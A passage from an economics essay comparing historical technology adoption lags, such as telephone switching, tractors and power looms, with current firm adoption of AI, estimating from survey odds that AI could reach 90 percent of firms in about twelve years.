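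The best-known figures for adoption lags measure a different period, from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that this took 45 years on average. That period includes the years when the technology was still worse than what it replaced, and it may end long before the technology handles most of the work in that country. For telephone switching in the United States, counting from invention to the halfway point gives 47 years instead of 19.

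Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The average was 117 years for spinning machines, 65 for tractors, 51 for telephones, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Across the whole set, the lag shrank by about 1.1 percent for each year later that a technology was invented, halving roughly every 62 years. Lags also vary widely across countries and technologies. In the estimates of *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), the lag at the 90th percentile is ten times the lag at the 10th.

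The decline in lags is probably real, but the newest figures exaggerate it. The data end in 2023 and 4G dates from 2009, so no country could have a 4G lag of more than 14 years. Leaving out unfinished crossings makes recent ones look fast in the same way. 4G also improved on networks that already existed. The average lag was 56 years for solar power, counting from the silicon cell of 1954, and 37 years for electric cars, counting from a 1973 prototype. Fink and colleagues' summary gives a lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, but their table lists only two such technologies, with lags of 7 and 2 years.

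A more useful measure of replacement is the time a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual users. Manuelli and Seshadri cite one study in which 21 innovations took an average of 15 years, and another in which most of 265 innovations took 15 to 30 years. Hybrid corn took only 4 to 12 years. Farmers could plant it with the equipment and methods they already had, whereas AT&T had to redesign much of its business.

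### How fast firms are adopting AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the models improve quickly. They treat improving AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them as separate processes. In their view, adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and laws can change. They compare AI with electricity, which did little for factories until owners reorganised production around it. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

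AI may spread faster than telephone automation did, because a firm can start using an AI model on the computers it already has, while AT&T had to replace exchanges and handsets. AI can also do some of the work needed to adopt it, such as writing the code that connects it to a company's records. AT&T took decades to work out dozens of such adjustments, and AI might find many of them much sooner.

But AT&T also faced obstacles outside engineering: regulators had to approve its prices, and some callers were angry at having to dial. Similarly, a hospital that lets AI diagnose patients still has to decide who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. The objection is therefore strongest for work that a firm can hand over without changing much else. Programming at an AI company is close to this kind of work, which helps explain how quickly Claude took over most of the coding at Anthropic.

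Most firms are far behind. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 18 percent of firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22 percent in July 2026. We can compare this pace with older technologies by assuming that adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, on which the odds of using a technology grow by a constant percentage:

odds = share of firms using it / share not using it

The odds rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in eight months, a factor of about 1.285. Going from 10 to 90 percent multiplies the odds by 81, which at that pace takes

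8 months × ln(81) / ln(1.285) ≈ 140 months

or nearly 12 years. Half of firms would be using AI by late 2029 and 90 percent by about 2035. Because the survey figures are rounded, the true pace could imply anything from 9 to 16 years. AI is thus spreading at about the speed of a fairly fast older technology, which fits neither a sudden takeover nor a transition of many decades.

Two figures eight months apart can't show whether adoption will speed up, though. They also measure whether firms use AI, not how much work it has replaced. A firm that drafts one letter a week with AI counts the same as one that has automated its whole customer service department. The survey figures are therefore more like the share of farms with a tractor than the share of pulling power that tractors supplied, and the two measures could again be many years apart, in either direction.

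### What adoption reveals about capability

Low adoption is weak evidence that a machine can't do the work. In 1930 two-thirds of AT&T's system still relied on operators, 13 years after automatic switches had matched them. A forecaster who used the year operators disappeared as the year machines matched them would have been up to 61 years too late. Similarly, 78 percent of American firms reported no use of AI in July 2026, but we can infer little from that about what the best models could do that month.

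High adoption can make machines seem more capable than they are. Mill owners installed Horrocks's loom when it was barely half as fast as a good weaver, because it was cheap to run. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code before July 2026, when AI first beat the best competitive programmers.

Comparing different users is more informative than looking at total adoption. Wheat farmers bought tractors while corn farmers kept their horses, mainly because early tractors couldn't do much of the work on a corn farm. Machines replaced Ulster's linen weavers later than cotton weavers, although both did similar work on similar looms, because wages in Ulster were lower. If firms that pay the same price for AI use it for one task but not another, the reason may be a gap in its abilities, unless law or custom explains the difference. If they use it for the same task only where wages are high, its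 abilities are probably not the obstacle.

Slow adoption can also delay the point at which machines outperform people. Loom makers nearly doubled the speed of Horrocks's design while mills were using it, and Allen doubts that anyone would have paid for those improvements if the slow version had found no buyers. AI developers can use programming problems to improve their systems without any customers, but they may need hospitals to adopt an imperfect system before they can learn how to make a good one.
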